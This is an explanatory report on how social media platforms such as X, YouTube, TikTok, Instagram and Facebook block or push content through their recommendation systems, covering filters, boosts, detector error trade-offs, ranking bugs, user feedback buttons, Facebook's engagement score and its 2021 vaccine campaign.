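### Controls that block and controls that push

The controls differ in what the operator has to know to use them well.

| Control | Effect | What the operator has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Blocks | How to recognise an unwanted item |
| Demotion, which lowers an item's rank without removing it | Blocks in part | Which items to lower |
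| Negative weight | Blocks in part | Which reactions mark an unwanted item |
| Rollback, or returning to an earlier version | Blocks | Which earlier version was acceptable |
| Switching off the ranking | Blocks | That users are better off without it |
| Positive weight | Pushes | Which action goes with the wanted result |
| Boost | Pushes | Which items or authors to raise |
| Reserved slot | Pushes | What to put there |
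| New training objective | Pushes | A measurable target, with data on it |

The operator needs only to recognise something bad to use most of the blocking controls, but the pushing controls require it to know what would be good, or at least which measurable quantity goes along with what is good. The reserved slot is the least demanding pushing control if the operator cares only about placement, because someone can choose the item directly.

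Some of these controls can be described as either a boost or a demotion. The 75% multiplier on the scores of strangers' posts produces the same order as raising the scores of all other posts by a third. Demotion is weaker than removal. X's code keeps a badly received post at a score just above zero, so the post can still appear if there is nothing better to show.

X's labels for problem posts have different effects. Antipov describes one that hides a post from strangers but leaves it visible to followers, and another that can confine a post to its author's own page. A label named "FOR_EMERGENCY_USE_ONLY" puts a post behind a warning and keeps it out of the home feed. X has also added a filter specifically for the 2026 Brazilian elections, to comply with the country's electoral law.

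X can easily roll back a weight by restoring its old value. Restoring an earlier model is less satisfactory, because the old copy might handle new topics and users poorly even if it brings back the old behaviour. X trains Phoenix continuously, and helloai warns that the frozen copy in the release will become outdated.

The boost for little-known authors is a push with a limited aim. X can use it to ensure that newcomers get an audience, but the rest of the system determines which ones. In the August version, X could lift one post towards the fifteenth or sixteenth position if its author had fewer than 1,000 followers and fewer than 1,000 people had seen it. By December, according to Mick, the boost covered accounts with up to 50,000 followers but showed their posts only to people who read the language they were written in.

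### What X has not published

Musk promised in January to publish all the code that recommends posts and advertisements, and to update it every four weeks. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) noted that the first release contained no weights, no training data and nothing on advertisements. The next major update came almost four months later, in May, and added a small trained copy of Phoenix that outsiders can run, and the code that places advertisements in the feed. The August version added the weights, much of the filtering system and the code for training Phoenix. It made the published code 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

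The anonymous list *What's missing* records what X still withheld in August. Outsiders don't have the learned parameters of the Phoenix model that X actually runs, so they can calculate scores only from assumed or simulated probabilities. They also lack the auction that selects advertisements and the instructions for Grox, a set of Grok-based classifiers for spam and other violations. X has replaced several severity cut-offs with the placeholder 9.99. These cut-offs matter greatly for negative control because they set how serious a violation must be before X hides a post.

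Publication also does not prove that X runs the same code. *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (TechNews, 2026) reports that Musk promised in July that outside reviewers would check this. Even an exact match on one day would soon stop being useful, since X can change its settings at any time and gives some of them different values in different experimental groups. The release is good evidence of which kinds of control X has, but weaker evidence of how X has set them for a given user today.

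### Putting a chosen item in front of people

Operators can place a particular item in front of users, as they do every day with advertisements. Most advertisers on social networks bid in auctions, but some buy guaranteed delivery, in which the platform promises a fixed number of showings by a certain date and usually owes compensation if it falls short. In 2016 Twitter began selling the top advertising position in users' timelines to one advertiser at a time for 24 hours.

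Guaranteed delivery works because the platform can count the showings and adjust how often it shows the advertisement. Suppose an advertiser buys a million showings over ten days, and the platform has three million suitable places a day. It needs 100,000 showings a day, or one place in 30. If it has delivered only 400,000 after five days, it needs 120,000 a day for the rest of the contract, so it raises the advertisement's share to one place in 25. The platform can meet the contract even if nobody buys the product.

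TikTok has done something similar with ordinary videos. In January 2023 the journalist Emily Baker-White reported in Forbes that TikTok employees could pick a video and push it into users' feeds until it reached a set number of views, which they called "heating". According to an internal document, heated videos received 1–2% of all daily views. TikTok confirmed that it promoted some videos, to vary what people saw and introduce celebrities and new creators. It said promoted content made up about 0.002% of the videos in American feeds.

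If TikTok was counting separate videos, both figures can be right only if a heated video got 500 to 1,000 times as many views as an average one. If it was counting each time a video was shown, the figures conflict, unless heating was far rarer in the United States than elsewhere. Either way, staff could give a video an audience that the recommender would not have given it.

The power to push videos also needs protection against unauthorised use, much as a weapon does. Forbes reported that some employees had heated their own videos or those of people close to them, and that one account gained more than three million views this way. TikTok replied that only a few people could approve promotions in the United States. Since January 2026, a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese owners has been responsible for retraining the American recommender, so it is less clear who can heat a video there now.

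The most direct example comes from Twitter. In February 2023 Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in the newsletter Platformer that a post by Musk about the Super Bowl had received about 9 million views, and one by President Biden about 29 million. Musk demanded a remedy, and engineers multiplied the scores of his posts by 1,000. With like and reply weights of 1, an ordinary post can score at most 2, and only if the user is certain to both like it and reply. With the multiplier, a post by Musk would score 2 if the user had a 0.2% chance of liking it and no chance of replying. The engineers soon reduced the multiplier, according to the same report.

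The code that Twitter published the following month contained a tag for posts by Musk. The tag was in the part of the system that measures performance, so it is not evidence of a boost. helloai found neither the tag nor any special treatment of Musk's posts in the May 2026 code, but cautions that the parts X had not published could contain either. X could also restore a boost without retraining the model, because the weights and multipliers are settings.

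## How reliably can operators block or remove what they do not want?

To block unwanted items, operators need a description of them, a detector that picks them out, and a rule that the system applies. Each of these can fail while the others work.

YouTube put all of them in place in 2019 for "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules without doing so. Its January announcement described the target by example: phony miracle cures for serious illnesses, claims that the earth is flat, and blatantly false accounts of events like 9/11. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* explains how the company built the detector. Outside evaluators rated videos using public guidelines, with up to nine opinions per video and doctors for medical claims, and YouTube trained models on the ratings. Under the rule, borderline videos stayed on the site but the recommender showed them less.

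A description is of little use without a detector. Facebook wanted to limit anti-vaccine comments in 2021 but could not reliably detect them.

### Missed items and wrongful removals

Most detectors give each item a score, and the system removes items that score above a threshold the operator chooses. A platform might receive a million videos a day, of which 10,000 show real violence. The figures in this table are invented, but operators face a similar choice with any imperfect detector.

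| Removal threshold | Violent videos removed | Violent videos missed | Harmless videos removed | Share of removals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 495 | 8% |
| 0.7 | 8,500 | 1,500 | 4,950 | 37% |
| 0.4 | 9,700 | 300 | 39,600 | 80% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.4 removes another 1,200 violent videos but also 34,650 more harmless ones, about 29 for each violent one.

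Wrongful removals accumulate mainly because unwanted items are rare. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used a version of ChatGPT to identify TikTok videos on certain topics and checked the results against four human raters. ChatGPT found 91.5% of the sports betting videos, and 99.2% of the videos it flagged were about sports betting. But about half of the videos in that test were about betting, and the published figures are consistent with one false alarm among the roughly 157 others. With the same detection and false alarm rates, a larger share of flags would be wrong in a feed where betting videos were rarer.

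In a TikTok feed without personalisation, only 1.5% of videos were about betting. Out of 10,000 such videos, the classifier would find about 137 of the 150 on betting and wrongly flag about 63 others, so nearly a third of its flags would be wrong. This estimate is rough because it is based on a single false alarm, but the same classifier's flags are certain to be less reliable where its target is rarer.

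Operators can demote doubtful items instead of removing them. Facebook demotes posts that its systems flag as possible rule violations but that people have not yet reviewed, according to The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022). The platform in the table could remove everything above 0.9 and demote everything between 0.4 and 0.9. It would then leave only 300 violent videos at full reach and remove only 495 harmless ones, but another 39,105 harmless videos would lose part of their audience.

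An operator can also start from the error rate it is willing to accept. De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, do this for videos that users reject. Their method shows a user only items that score above a cut-off, and uses past data from *n* users to find the lowest cut-off that satisfies

n/(n + 1) × R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

where R is the average share of rejected items in those users' lists and α is the accepted limit. With 999 users and a limit of 1%, R has to be about 0.9% or less. The limit then holds on average for new users who resemble the old ones, but an unlucky individual can still see far more. A higher cut-off also shortens the list, so De Toni and colleagues fill the gaps with videos that the user has already watched without complaint.

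### YouTube's 70% reduction

By the autumn of 2019, YouTube had made more than 30 changes to curb borderline videos. It reported that Americans were spending 70% less time, on average, watching such videos recommended from channels they did not subscribe to. The company compared 17 September to 14 October with January, when it first acted.

That is a large effect for a control that removed nothing from the site. But 30% of the viewing remained, and the figure excludes videos reached through subscriptions, searches or links from elsewhere. YouTube reported no comparison group and had also been favouring established news organisations in its "watch next" panel, so the filter may not have caused the whole effect.

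Outsiders could check very little of this. They could see what YouTube recommended to them or to test accounts, but YouTube did not publish a list of borderline videos or the hours it used to calculate the percentage. It was still "exploring options" for letting outside researchers study its systems.

YouTube also did not explain how it identified borderline videos when it measured the result. If it used the same detector that did the blocking, the count left out any video the detector missed. If that detector covered 80% of borderline viewing and the other 20% did not change, a measured fall of 70% would be a real fall of 56%.

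### Blocks that stopped working

In October 2021 Facebook's engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. Outside fact-checkers had already reviewed the posts, so the fault was not in detection. The feed was spreading posts from repeat offenders instead of demoting them, and views of their posts rose by as much as 30%. According to an internal report that The Verge obtained in March 2022, Facebook's systems also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media.

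The engineers could not find the cause, and watched the surge subside after a few weeks and then flare up repeatedly until they fixed the problem on 11 March 2022. The failure therefore lasted a little over five months at most, although The Verge reported six. Meta, Facebook's parent company, traced it to a software bug that dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect for about two years.

The size of the failure is less clear. According to the internal report, as much as half of all News Feed views had been exposed to potential "integrity risks", which does not mean that half of the posts were harmful. Meta acknowledged five episodes with "small, temporary increases to internal metrics", and later complained that The Verge had "vastly overstated" the bug, as TechHQ reports. Both accounts could be true. If the offenders' posts normally made up 0.5% of views, a 30% rise would increase their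 share by only 0.15 percentage points. Meta also said that the bug did not affect posts that qualified for deletion, so removal, the stronger control, still worked.

A failed demotion is hard to notice because the feed fills up as usual. The US military tests its launch procedures with practice messages. A feed's operator could similarly plant posts that its system should demote and measure how far they spread.

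Instagram, which Meta also owns, had a shorter but more visible failure in February 2025. Users around the world suddenly found their feeds of Reels, Instagram's short videos, full of fights, injuries and deaths. *Meta apologizes, fixes glitch that caused violent video recommendations on Reels* (Duffy, 2025) dates the complaints to 25 February, while CBS News dates them to the 26th. Meta apologised on the 27th and said it had fixed an "error", so the worst of it probably lasted no more than three days. PetaPixel's *Meta Apologizes for Recommending Violent Content to Instagram Users* (2025) reports that some of the videos received millions of views, but that Instagram would not say how many people had seen them.

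Meta never explained the cause, but CBS News' *Meta apologizes for error that exposed some Instagram users to violent content* notes that the videos carried a "sensitive content" label. So Instagram's detector had recognised at least some of them, and the rule that should have kept them out of recommendations failed. People who had chosen the strictest content setting also saw gore.

The block sometimes failed on ordinary days too. In a later investigation, CBS News identified more than 600 Instagram accounts that posted real violence, and found that Instagram was recommending over 300 accounts whose posts it had already flagged. The detector was also inconsistent. On one day in April, an account posted a video of a car hitting a pedestrian and another of a crash throwing someone onto a highway. Instagram put a warning on the first but not the second.

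Some of this was due to policy, not ability. TikTok bans videos of death and injury that Instagram only covers with a warning, and researchers at Flinders University found that up to 90% of people choose to uncover such posts. When CBS News searched both apps for the same 30 or so terms, it found 116 relevant accounts with 4.4 million followers on Instagram, and 40 accounts with 132,000 followers on TikTok. The search may have missed more accounts on TikTok if people who post there avoid the obvious words. But one person who ran gore accounts said that TikTok had removed his posts "instantly", which suggests that Meta could block much more if it accepted the trade-offs.

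### Do users' own blocking buttons work?

Platforms leave part of the blocking to users. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* reports a 2022 test of YouTube's feedback buttons with 22,722 volunteers, who installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to every video. Mozilla randomly assigned the volunteers to groups. In each of four groups, pressing the button sent YouTube one particular kind of feedback, while in a control group it sent nothing. Research assistants then compared about 40,000 pairs of rejected and later recommended videos, and counted a recommendation as bad if it was too similar to the rejected video.

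Mozilla's *Does this button work?* found that YouTube's most effective feedback option, "Don't recommend channel", prevented only 43% of bad recommendations. Removing the video from the watch history prevented 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%. These percentages come from pairs of videos that Mozilla had selected as likely matches. Bad recommendations were fairly rare overall, making up about 2.3% of all recommendations to the control group.

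Even the most literal instruction, telling YouTube not to recommend a channel, did not fully block it. Videos from a rejected channel made up about 0.4% of later recommendations in the control group and about 0.1% among people who had given the instruction. Mozilla could not rule out that some of those people had gone back to the channel on their own.

According to 9to5Google, YouTube objected that its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers. The dispute is therefore partly about what the controls are meant to block. Someone who rejects a video about the war in Ukraine may want to avoid that video, its channel or all videos about the war, and YouTube cannot determine which from one click.

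Another YouTube test in the same year found a very different figure for the same button. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, created automated accounts that each watched 40 videos on one political or religious topic and then repeatedly tried to remove that topic from their recommendations. "Not interested" removed 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage, but no method significantly reduced those beside a video already playing.

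Differences in study design explain much of the gap between 88% and 11%. The automated accounts targeted a single topic and clicked the button whenever it appeared, while Mozilla's volunteers rejected all sorts of videos and otherwise used YouTube as they liked. The higher figure shows how well the button can work for someone persistent, but the lower one is probably closer to most people's experience. Of the 300 American users whom Liu and colleagues surveyed, 44% did not know that the button existed.

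Kaplan and colleagues found the same pattern on TikTok. They copied one account's viewing history onto others, so that the accounts differed only in what they did next. Cooking videos filled 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for those that skipped them and 4.75% for those that marked them "Not interested". Compared with watching, skipping cut the topic's share of the feed by 48%, and marking videos "Not interested" cut it by 84%.

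The researchers then repeated the test with cooking, fitness and sports betting, and had some accounts start watching the topic again. Compared with accounts that kept rejecting it, the topic returned in 11 of 15 runs after skipping and in 5 of 15 after use of the button. Because these accounts had resumed watching, the results don't show that the block wears off by itself. TikTok could reasonably treat renewed watching as a change of mind, though someone trying to give up gambling might prefer a block that stays in place even if they briefly start watching again.

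Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, did not always manage the simpler task of withholding videos that users had already rejected. De Toni and colleagues examined a month of its data from 2022, covering 7,601 users who had rejected or reported at least one video. Kuaishou later showed about 8% of them a video they had already rejected. It could have avoided this by keeping a record of rejected videos, without having to judge which topics were similar.

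Platforms learn slowly from such feedback because users rarely give it. In the same data, more than 95% of these users rejected fewer than 1% of videos. They also watched about as large a fraction of a rejected video as of any other, so viewing time is a poor way to detect dislike that users don't report.

Audits of child-safety tools report high failure rates, but the audits cover more than blocking. Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) tested 47 Instagram tools and rated 30 ineffective or no longer available, nine limited and eight fully working. Campaigners for stricter laws helped write it, and Meta called the findings erroneous and misleading, according to tech360.tv's *Instagram Teen Safety Features Found Flawed, Report Says*.

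A wider audit in 2026 tested child safety features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. NYU's *Many Child Safety Features on Social Apps Don't Work, Report Finds* reports that 51 of the 86 features (59%) were "broken, buried, or missing". According to the Social Science Research Council, the testers asked whether each feature worked as described and whether a child could realistically use it. A working filter deep in the settings therefore counts as a failure, so the 59% is not an error rate for filters. But some failures were straightforward. On Snapchat, adult accounts could find and message teenagers without restriction.

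### Evasion and replacement

People who want an audience adapt to whatever the operator blocks. Kaplan and colleagues decided against using hashtags to classify videos partly because posters switch to euphemisms and codes when they suspect that TikTok is suppressing a word. A detector trained only on the earlier words will miss these substitutes.

Meta's advertising rules keep out many gambling sites, cryptocurrency apps and pornography agencies, so these businesses pay the owners of Instagram pages that show gore to post their promotions as ordinary videos. Meta's advertisement filter doesn't catch these promotions because they never pass through the advertising system. The owners told CBS News that they usually delete the promotions after 24 hours, before Instagram flags them. Other buyers take over a whole page, delete its posts and change its name, but keep its followers.

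Posters can also try again. If a detector catches 90% of violent clips and someone uploads ten altered versions of one clip, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, assuming the detector's errors are independent. The coded lock on a nuclear weapon guards against this by allowing only a few tries. A platform can suspend repeat offenders, but new accounts are easy to create. Matthew Furman, a student in Arizona, told CBS News that he ran more than 40 violent pages from 12 phones.

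Secrecy about how a block works makes it harder to evade, but also prevents outsiders from checking it. Facebook officials told The Verge that they hoped to explain more about demotion but feared that doing so would help people game it. X made a similar choice when it published its ranking weights but withheld the severity cut-offs of its safety filters.

Even when nobody is trying to get around a block, the video that replaces a blocked one is often similar, because the predictions that ranked the first video highly also rank similar videos highly. One of Mozilla's participants removed a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough for lunch and what happened to her bones. A week later, YouTube was recommending one about a father who ate silica gel for breakfast and what happened to his stomach. Three months later, it was still recommending videos in the same format.

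YouTube could prevent this by blocking everything that resembles a rejected video. But the more loosely it defines resemblance, the more acceptable videos it blocks, so the operator again has to choose between missing some unwanted videos and wrongly removing acceptable ones.

### Stopping a behaviour and undoing its effects

A block affects only what the platform shows afterwards. Furman estimated that he gained about 200,000 followers on the day of Instagram's error, when the recommender revived months-old posts. Correcting the error stopped the extra recommendations, but it did not remove those followers, who could still see his new posts. A school counsellor in Utah recalled fourth graders joking on the day of the error about what they had seen.

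Meta said the Facebook bug had no lasting effect on "our metrics", but those measure things the company counts, such as views, and not what readers came to believe. On X, some shifts in opinion have outlasted the algorithm that caused them, so even an operator that restores the old settings within minutes may be unable to reverse changes in what users believe.

Repair, unlike blocking, takes positive control. To correct a false post, the operator has to work out who saw it, show them a correction and hope that it persuades them.

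## What happened when platforms tried to bring about a chosen result?

In January 2018 Facebook changed its main feed, the News Feed, with the stated aim of improving its users' well-being. Adam Mosseri, who ran the feed, explained in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed* (Mosseri, 2018) that it would do more to connect people and less to have them consume media in isolation. Facebook planned to show more posts from friends and family and fewer from publishers. It hoped that, as a result, people would feel closer to each other and feel better.

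Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented the change as a sacrifice and predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook. The company said less about another motive, its fear that users would eventually leave. Hagey and Horwitz reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, using internal documents disclosed by former product manager Frances Haugen, that comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017 and that people were writing fewer posts of their own. Facebook's data scientists never worked out why the numbers were falling.

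### The points system

Facebook's staff had little more than a month to decide how much a comment should count compared with a like. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, says they surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also studied experiments in which some posts got extra likes or comments, to predict how many more posts each kind of feedback would encourage people to write.

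The result was a score called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text earned 5, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30. Facebook then adjusted the total for how close the two people interacting were, for example multiplying it by 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

These numbers did not match the survey responses well. Respondents had said that who they interacted with mattered more than how, yet a significant comment from a stranger earned 9 points, as many as nine likes earned before any adjustment for closeness. Many had also placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an exchange between the sharer and the sharer's friends, but a reshare with a few words added earned the maximum.

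Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society pointed out to Metz that the document didn't mention asking people about what the posts or comments contained. A long insult could therefore earn as many points as a long message of condolence.

### What the change did

Placement changed in the intended direction. According to figures from the data firm Comscore, cited by Hagey and Horwitz, BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018 compared with the previous six months, ABC News's by 12% and Breitbart's by 46%. Other things affect traffic too, but Facebook had warned publishers to expect a fall.

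The score also helped the business for a while. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. But it reduced daily use on Android phones in India, and by early 2019 the ranking team had concluded that it no longer made people open Facebook more often.

There is much less evidence on users' well-being. Users found posts shared by close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances, but in repeated surveys that summer many felt their feeds had become worse. Neither Hagey and Horwitz nor Metz reports a direct measurement of well-being, so it is unclear whether the change achieved its main stated aim.

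In the autumn of 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. One BuzzFeed list about things white people are guilty of saying had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race, while its articles on self-care and animals struggled. BuzzFeed had a motive to complain because it had lost traffic. But in November, a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed and to 13 other popular publishers and sites got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative.

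Political parties described similar pressure. The social media team of one Polish party estimated that the change had moved its posts from 50% negative to 80%. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers heard much the same in Taiwan and India, which is some evidence that politicians were not just blaming an algorithm for their own tactics.

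Outside researchers have found patterns that fit these complaints but do not prove them. In the first half of 2018, Facebook users shared posts by local Democratic parties in the United States almost 50% more often than posts by local Republican parties. A year later they shared Republican posts twice as often as Democratic ones, according to Miami University's *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility* (2022). But Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* dates the shift to late 2018, many months after the announcement. The researchers said they could not establish its cause without seeing the algorithm.

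*Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) compares what users saw after each of three Facebook changes with a statistical forecast of what they would have seen without it. The 2018 change had the largest effect on the make-up of feeds. It removed many non-political, low-engagement posts by Pages, which are the accounts of publishers and other organisations. Political posts probably survived because people argue about them, so Facebook could make a feed more political without anyone deciding to.

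### How a proxy parts from its goal

Comments were a reasonable proxy for conversation in 2017, since people who comment on each other's posts are often having a conversation. But Facebook measured that link before it arranged its feed to attract comments. Once it did, it promoted the posts with the most comments, including those that attracted them by starting quarrels. Publishers then noticed which posts did well and wrote more like them.

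Suppose that 1,000 views of a calm post produce 10 comments, 9 of them friendly, while 1,000 views of a provocative post produce 30 comments, 3 of them friendly. The table shows what happens to 10,000 views over the two steps, using invented figures.

| Stage | Views of calm posts | Views of provocative posts | All comments | Friendly comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 8,000 | 2,000 | 140 | 78 |
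| Ranking favours comments | 6,000 | 4,000 | 180 | 66 |
| Publishers adapt | 2,000 | 8,000 | 260 | 42 |

Comments rise by 86% and friendly comments fall by 46%. An engineer who looked only at the total would report a success.

The last row is hard to predict from a test. A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that the company had tried the points system on a subset of users three times before launch. Such a test can reveal the second row if somebody checks how friendly the comments are. But if it covers 1% of users, a publisher that switches to provocation gains among those users and loses among the other 99%, so it has no reason to switch until the whole platform changes.

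Ordinary users also adapted. Until 2020, a comment containing only a full stop counted for as much as 15 likes, and people posted such comments to push posts up the feed, according to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021).

Even friendship on Facebook had become a weaker sign of closeness. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, summarises an employee's May 2018 presentation. A good ranking model hides distant acquaintances' dull posts, so users lose almost nothing by accepting those people as friends. In the employee's view, a friend request had therefore come to mean only that the sender might one day care about something the other person shared.

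### The fixes and Facebook's defence

Facebook was slow to correct the weight its score gave the "angry" reaction. Merrill and Oremus report that an angry reaction counted as much as five likes in 2017 and four in 2018. Data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were especially likely to contain misinformation, abuse or low-quality news. Managers rejected proposals to reduce the weight that year, then cut it to 1.5 likes in 2020 and to zero that September.

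Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were as active as before. The steady activity is not surprising, because angry reactions were rare. Facebook counted 429 million a week, compared with 63 billion likes and 11 billion "love" reactions. At four points each, angry reactions would have contributed about 1.7 billion points a week, compared with 107 billion from likes and loves.

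The boosts also interfered with blocking. Facebook demoted some posts by halving their scores, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few reached a billion, and those could still top the feed after their scores were halved.

Facebook had introduced the MSI score for the sake of users' well-being. The score gave posts extra credit if people further along a chain of reshares seemed likely to comment on them or share them. In tests, reducing this credit for political and health posts limited false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, proposed extending it to other subjects. By her account, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact", which meant that a fix to the score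 could not substantially lower the score itself.

Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone defended the change by saying that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the ranking rewarded people for exploiting those divisions. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimisation in some way and that Facebook had a team to limit the damage. That team had proposed several of the fixes that managers rejected or delayed.

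### The drive to promote vaccination

On 15 March 2021 Facebook (2021) announced a campaign to bring 50 million people "a step closer" to getting a Covid-19 vaccine. It planned to show users where to book an appointment, put health information in their feeds and label posts about vaccines.

Facebook did not define what counted as a step. If opening the appointment tool counted, the company could meet the target just by placing the tool where people would open it, even if no additional people got vaccinated. That July, the company reported in *Moving Past the Finger Pointing* (Facebook, 2021) that 3.3 million Americans had used the tool. It also reported that more than 2 billion people had viewed reliable information about Covid-19 on Facebook since the pandemic began, but it had already claimed over 2 billion on the day the campaign started.

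The campaign ran into trouble in the comments. UNICEF and the World Health Organization would not use free advertising that Facebook had given them, because opponents of vaccination filled the comments on their posts. O'Sullivan, Duffy and colleagues report in *Facebook is having a tougher time managing vaccine misinformation* that UNICEF had a partial remedy on Instagram, where it could pin a comment with a helpful link above the others. Facebook could show a health message to millions of people, but anyone who opened the comments might find many people contradicting it.

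### How many comments were hostile?

The published estimates range from 41% to 67%, largely because Facebook's researchers counted different things.

| Estimate | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|
| About 41% | Comments on English-language vaccine posts that risked discouraging vaccination |
| Up to 60% | Comments on vaccine posts that were against vaccines or reluctant about them |
| More than 50% | Hesitant comments, as a share of those users actually viewed |
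| 67% | Comments leaning against vaccines in a random sample |

Mother Jones' *Facebook's Own Research Confirms It Is a Hotbed of Vaccine Denial* (2021) describes the early internal test that produced the 41% figure. WHYY's *Facebook froze as anti-vaccine comments swarmed users* gives the figure of up to 60%, an upper bound for a category that includes mere reluctance. Gizmodo lists the other two figures. The random sample seems to have contained only 110 comments, so with sampling error alone, the true share could be anywhere between about 58% and 76%.

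None of these figures is an estimate of how many comments were false, because a nervous question about side effects might count as reluctance but is not misinformation. First Draft's *Vaccine misinformation in Facebook comment sections* counted only misinformation and found it in about one in five comments on a small selection of posts by two Australian news organisations. Facebook said its internal research was unfinished and overstated the problem, although one of its researchers had written in February that the company had "no idea" of the scale.

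Facebook's researchers also found that opposition to vaccines was more common in comments than in the American and British populations. They worried that readers would come to see hesitancy as normal.

Facebook could not reliably find comments that expressed vaccine hesitancy. It had built its detectors for posts, and an employee described its ability to detect hesitancy in comments as "bad in English, and basically non-existent elsewhere". On one sample post, its systems were 20% more likely to flag comments in favour of vaccines as problematic than comments against them.

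Detection failed for some posts too. A Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal describes a meme that taunted vaccinated people with a caption of sheep's bleating. The software misidentified the bleating as Romanian and did not demote the post, which got more than 3 million views.

### Inability and unwillingness

Facebook was unable to do something if it knew of no action that would work, and unwilling if it knew of one but would not accept the tradeoffs. The two look the same from outside, so the best evidence of which it was is what the company knew when it decided.

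Facebook knew from its own experiment that a different ranking would improve what people saw about vaccines. Early in 2021, its researchers changed the feeds of more than 6,000 people in the United States, Mexico, Brazil and the Philippines to rank vaccine posts by trustworthiness instead of popularity. These people saw nearly 12% less material that fact-checkers had debunked and 8% more from health authorities. They also had 7% fewer negative interactions.

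According to the Sun Journal's report, apparently about the same test, the feed stopped favouring posts for their comments and reshares unless they came from a health authority, a mainstream news publisher or a close friend. Time spent on Facebook's apps fell by 0.06%, or about one second in half an hour, which is too small to distinguish from no change in a test of only about 6,000 people. The test may also have affected behaviour, since these people said they were more likely to keep their distance from others in public, but survey answers may differ from what people do.

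Facebook shelved some of the researchers' suggestions and adopted others about a month later. The delay mattered because about a tenth of Americans had received a first vaccine dose by then. Facebook said it had needed the time to consider and implement the changes. A spokesman said the company had applied the changes across its platform, which is consistent with this account if he meant only the ones it adopted.

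An even simpler option, which needed no detector, was to close the comments on vaccine posts. An employee supported this on 2 March as a stopgap until the detectors improved, but managers did not adopt it. It would also have silenced people with honest questions and the doctors who might have answered them. Imran Ahmed, who runs the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, said in a story carried by WHYY that Facebook kept the comments because they brought engagement and therefore advertising revenue, though he was inferring the motive as an outsider.

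By April, Facebook had cut the number of comments one person could make on posts by official health sources from 300 an hour to 13, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly found 41 percent of comments on vaccine posts*. That restrained the most prolific commenters, but one person could still post 312 comments a day.

| Aim | Did Facebook have a means? | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Remove hostile comments individually | Hardly, because detection was poor | Built a detector in haste |
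| Keep all comments off vaccine posts | Yes, by closing them | Limited comments per person |
| Show more from health authorities | Yes, by changing the ranking | Adopted part of the change after a delay |
| Persuade hesitant people | No reliable means known | Ran the campaign |

The first and last rows are mainly cases where the platform was unable to produce the result it wanted. However, Facebook's staff admitted that the company had invested too little in moderating comments, so its inability was partly a result of its earlier choices. In the middle two rows, Facebook had a way to produce the result but chose to use only part of it or something weaker.

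### Had Facebook lost control?

James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had become so complex that the company did not understand how its 2018 change might backfire. This supports the idea that Facebook had lost positive control, although the internal documents do not describe an earlier time when it could improve people's well-being at will. They show that Facebook could shift placement fairly precisely but was often surprised by the consequences.

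Facebook's critics argue that it had the control but preferred engagement. The evidence for this is strong for the ranking decisions. Zuckerberg made further repairs conditional on the engagement score, and the company kept a positive weight on angry reactions for more than a year after its researchers had linked them to misinformation. But engagement was not the only motive. Gizmodo's summaries of the documents describe a discussion of the political risk of removing too much, because conservatives were accusing Facebook of censorship. A preference for engagement also doesn't explain why the software mistook bleating for Romanian.

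It is also possible that no company could have controlled what people say and believe. Removing falsehoods about COVID vaccines would not have been enough, because many of the stories that discouraged vaccination were true. CIDRAP's *Study: Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* describes research that tested 130 headlines on thousands of people and used their answers to estimate the influence of 13,206 vaccine-related links on Facebook. True but misleading stories discouraged vaccination far more than false ones did, largely because many more people saw them.

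Facebook reported that vaccine hesitancy among its American users had fallen by about half between January and late summer 2021. Axios' *Facebook says it sees signs that COVID vaccine hesitancy is declining* (2021) notes that Facebook did not necessarily cause the decline. Hesitancy might have fallen as fast without the campaign, or faster without the comments.

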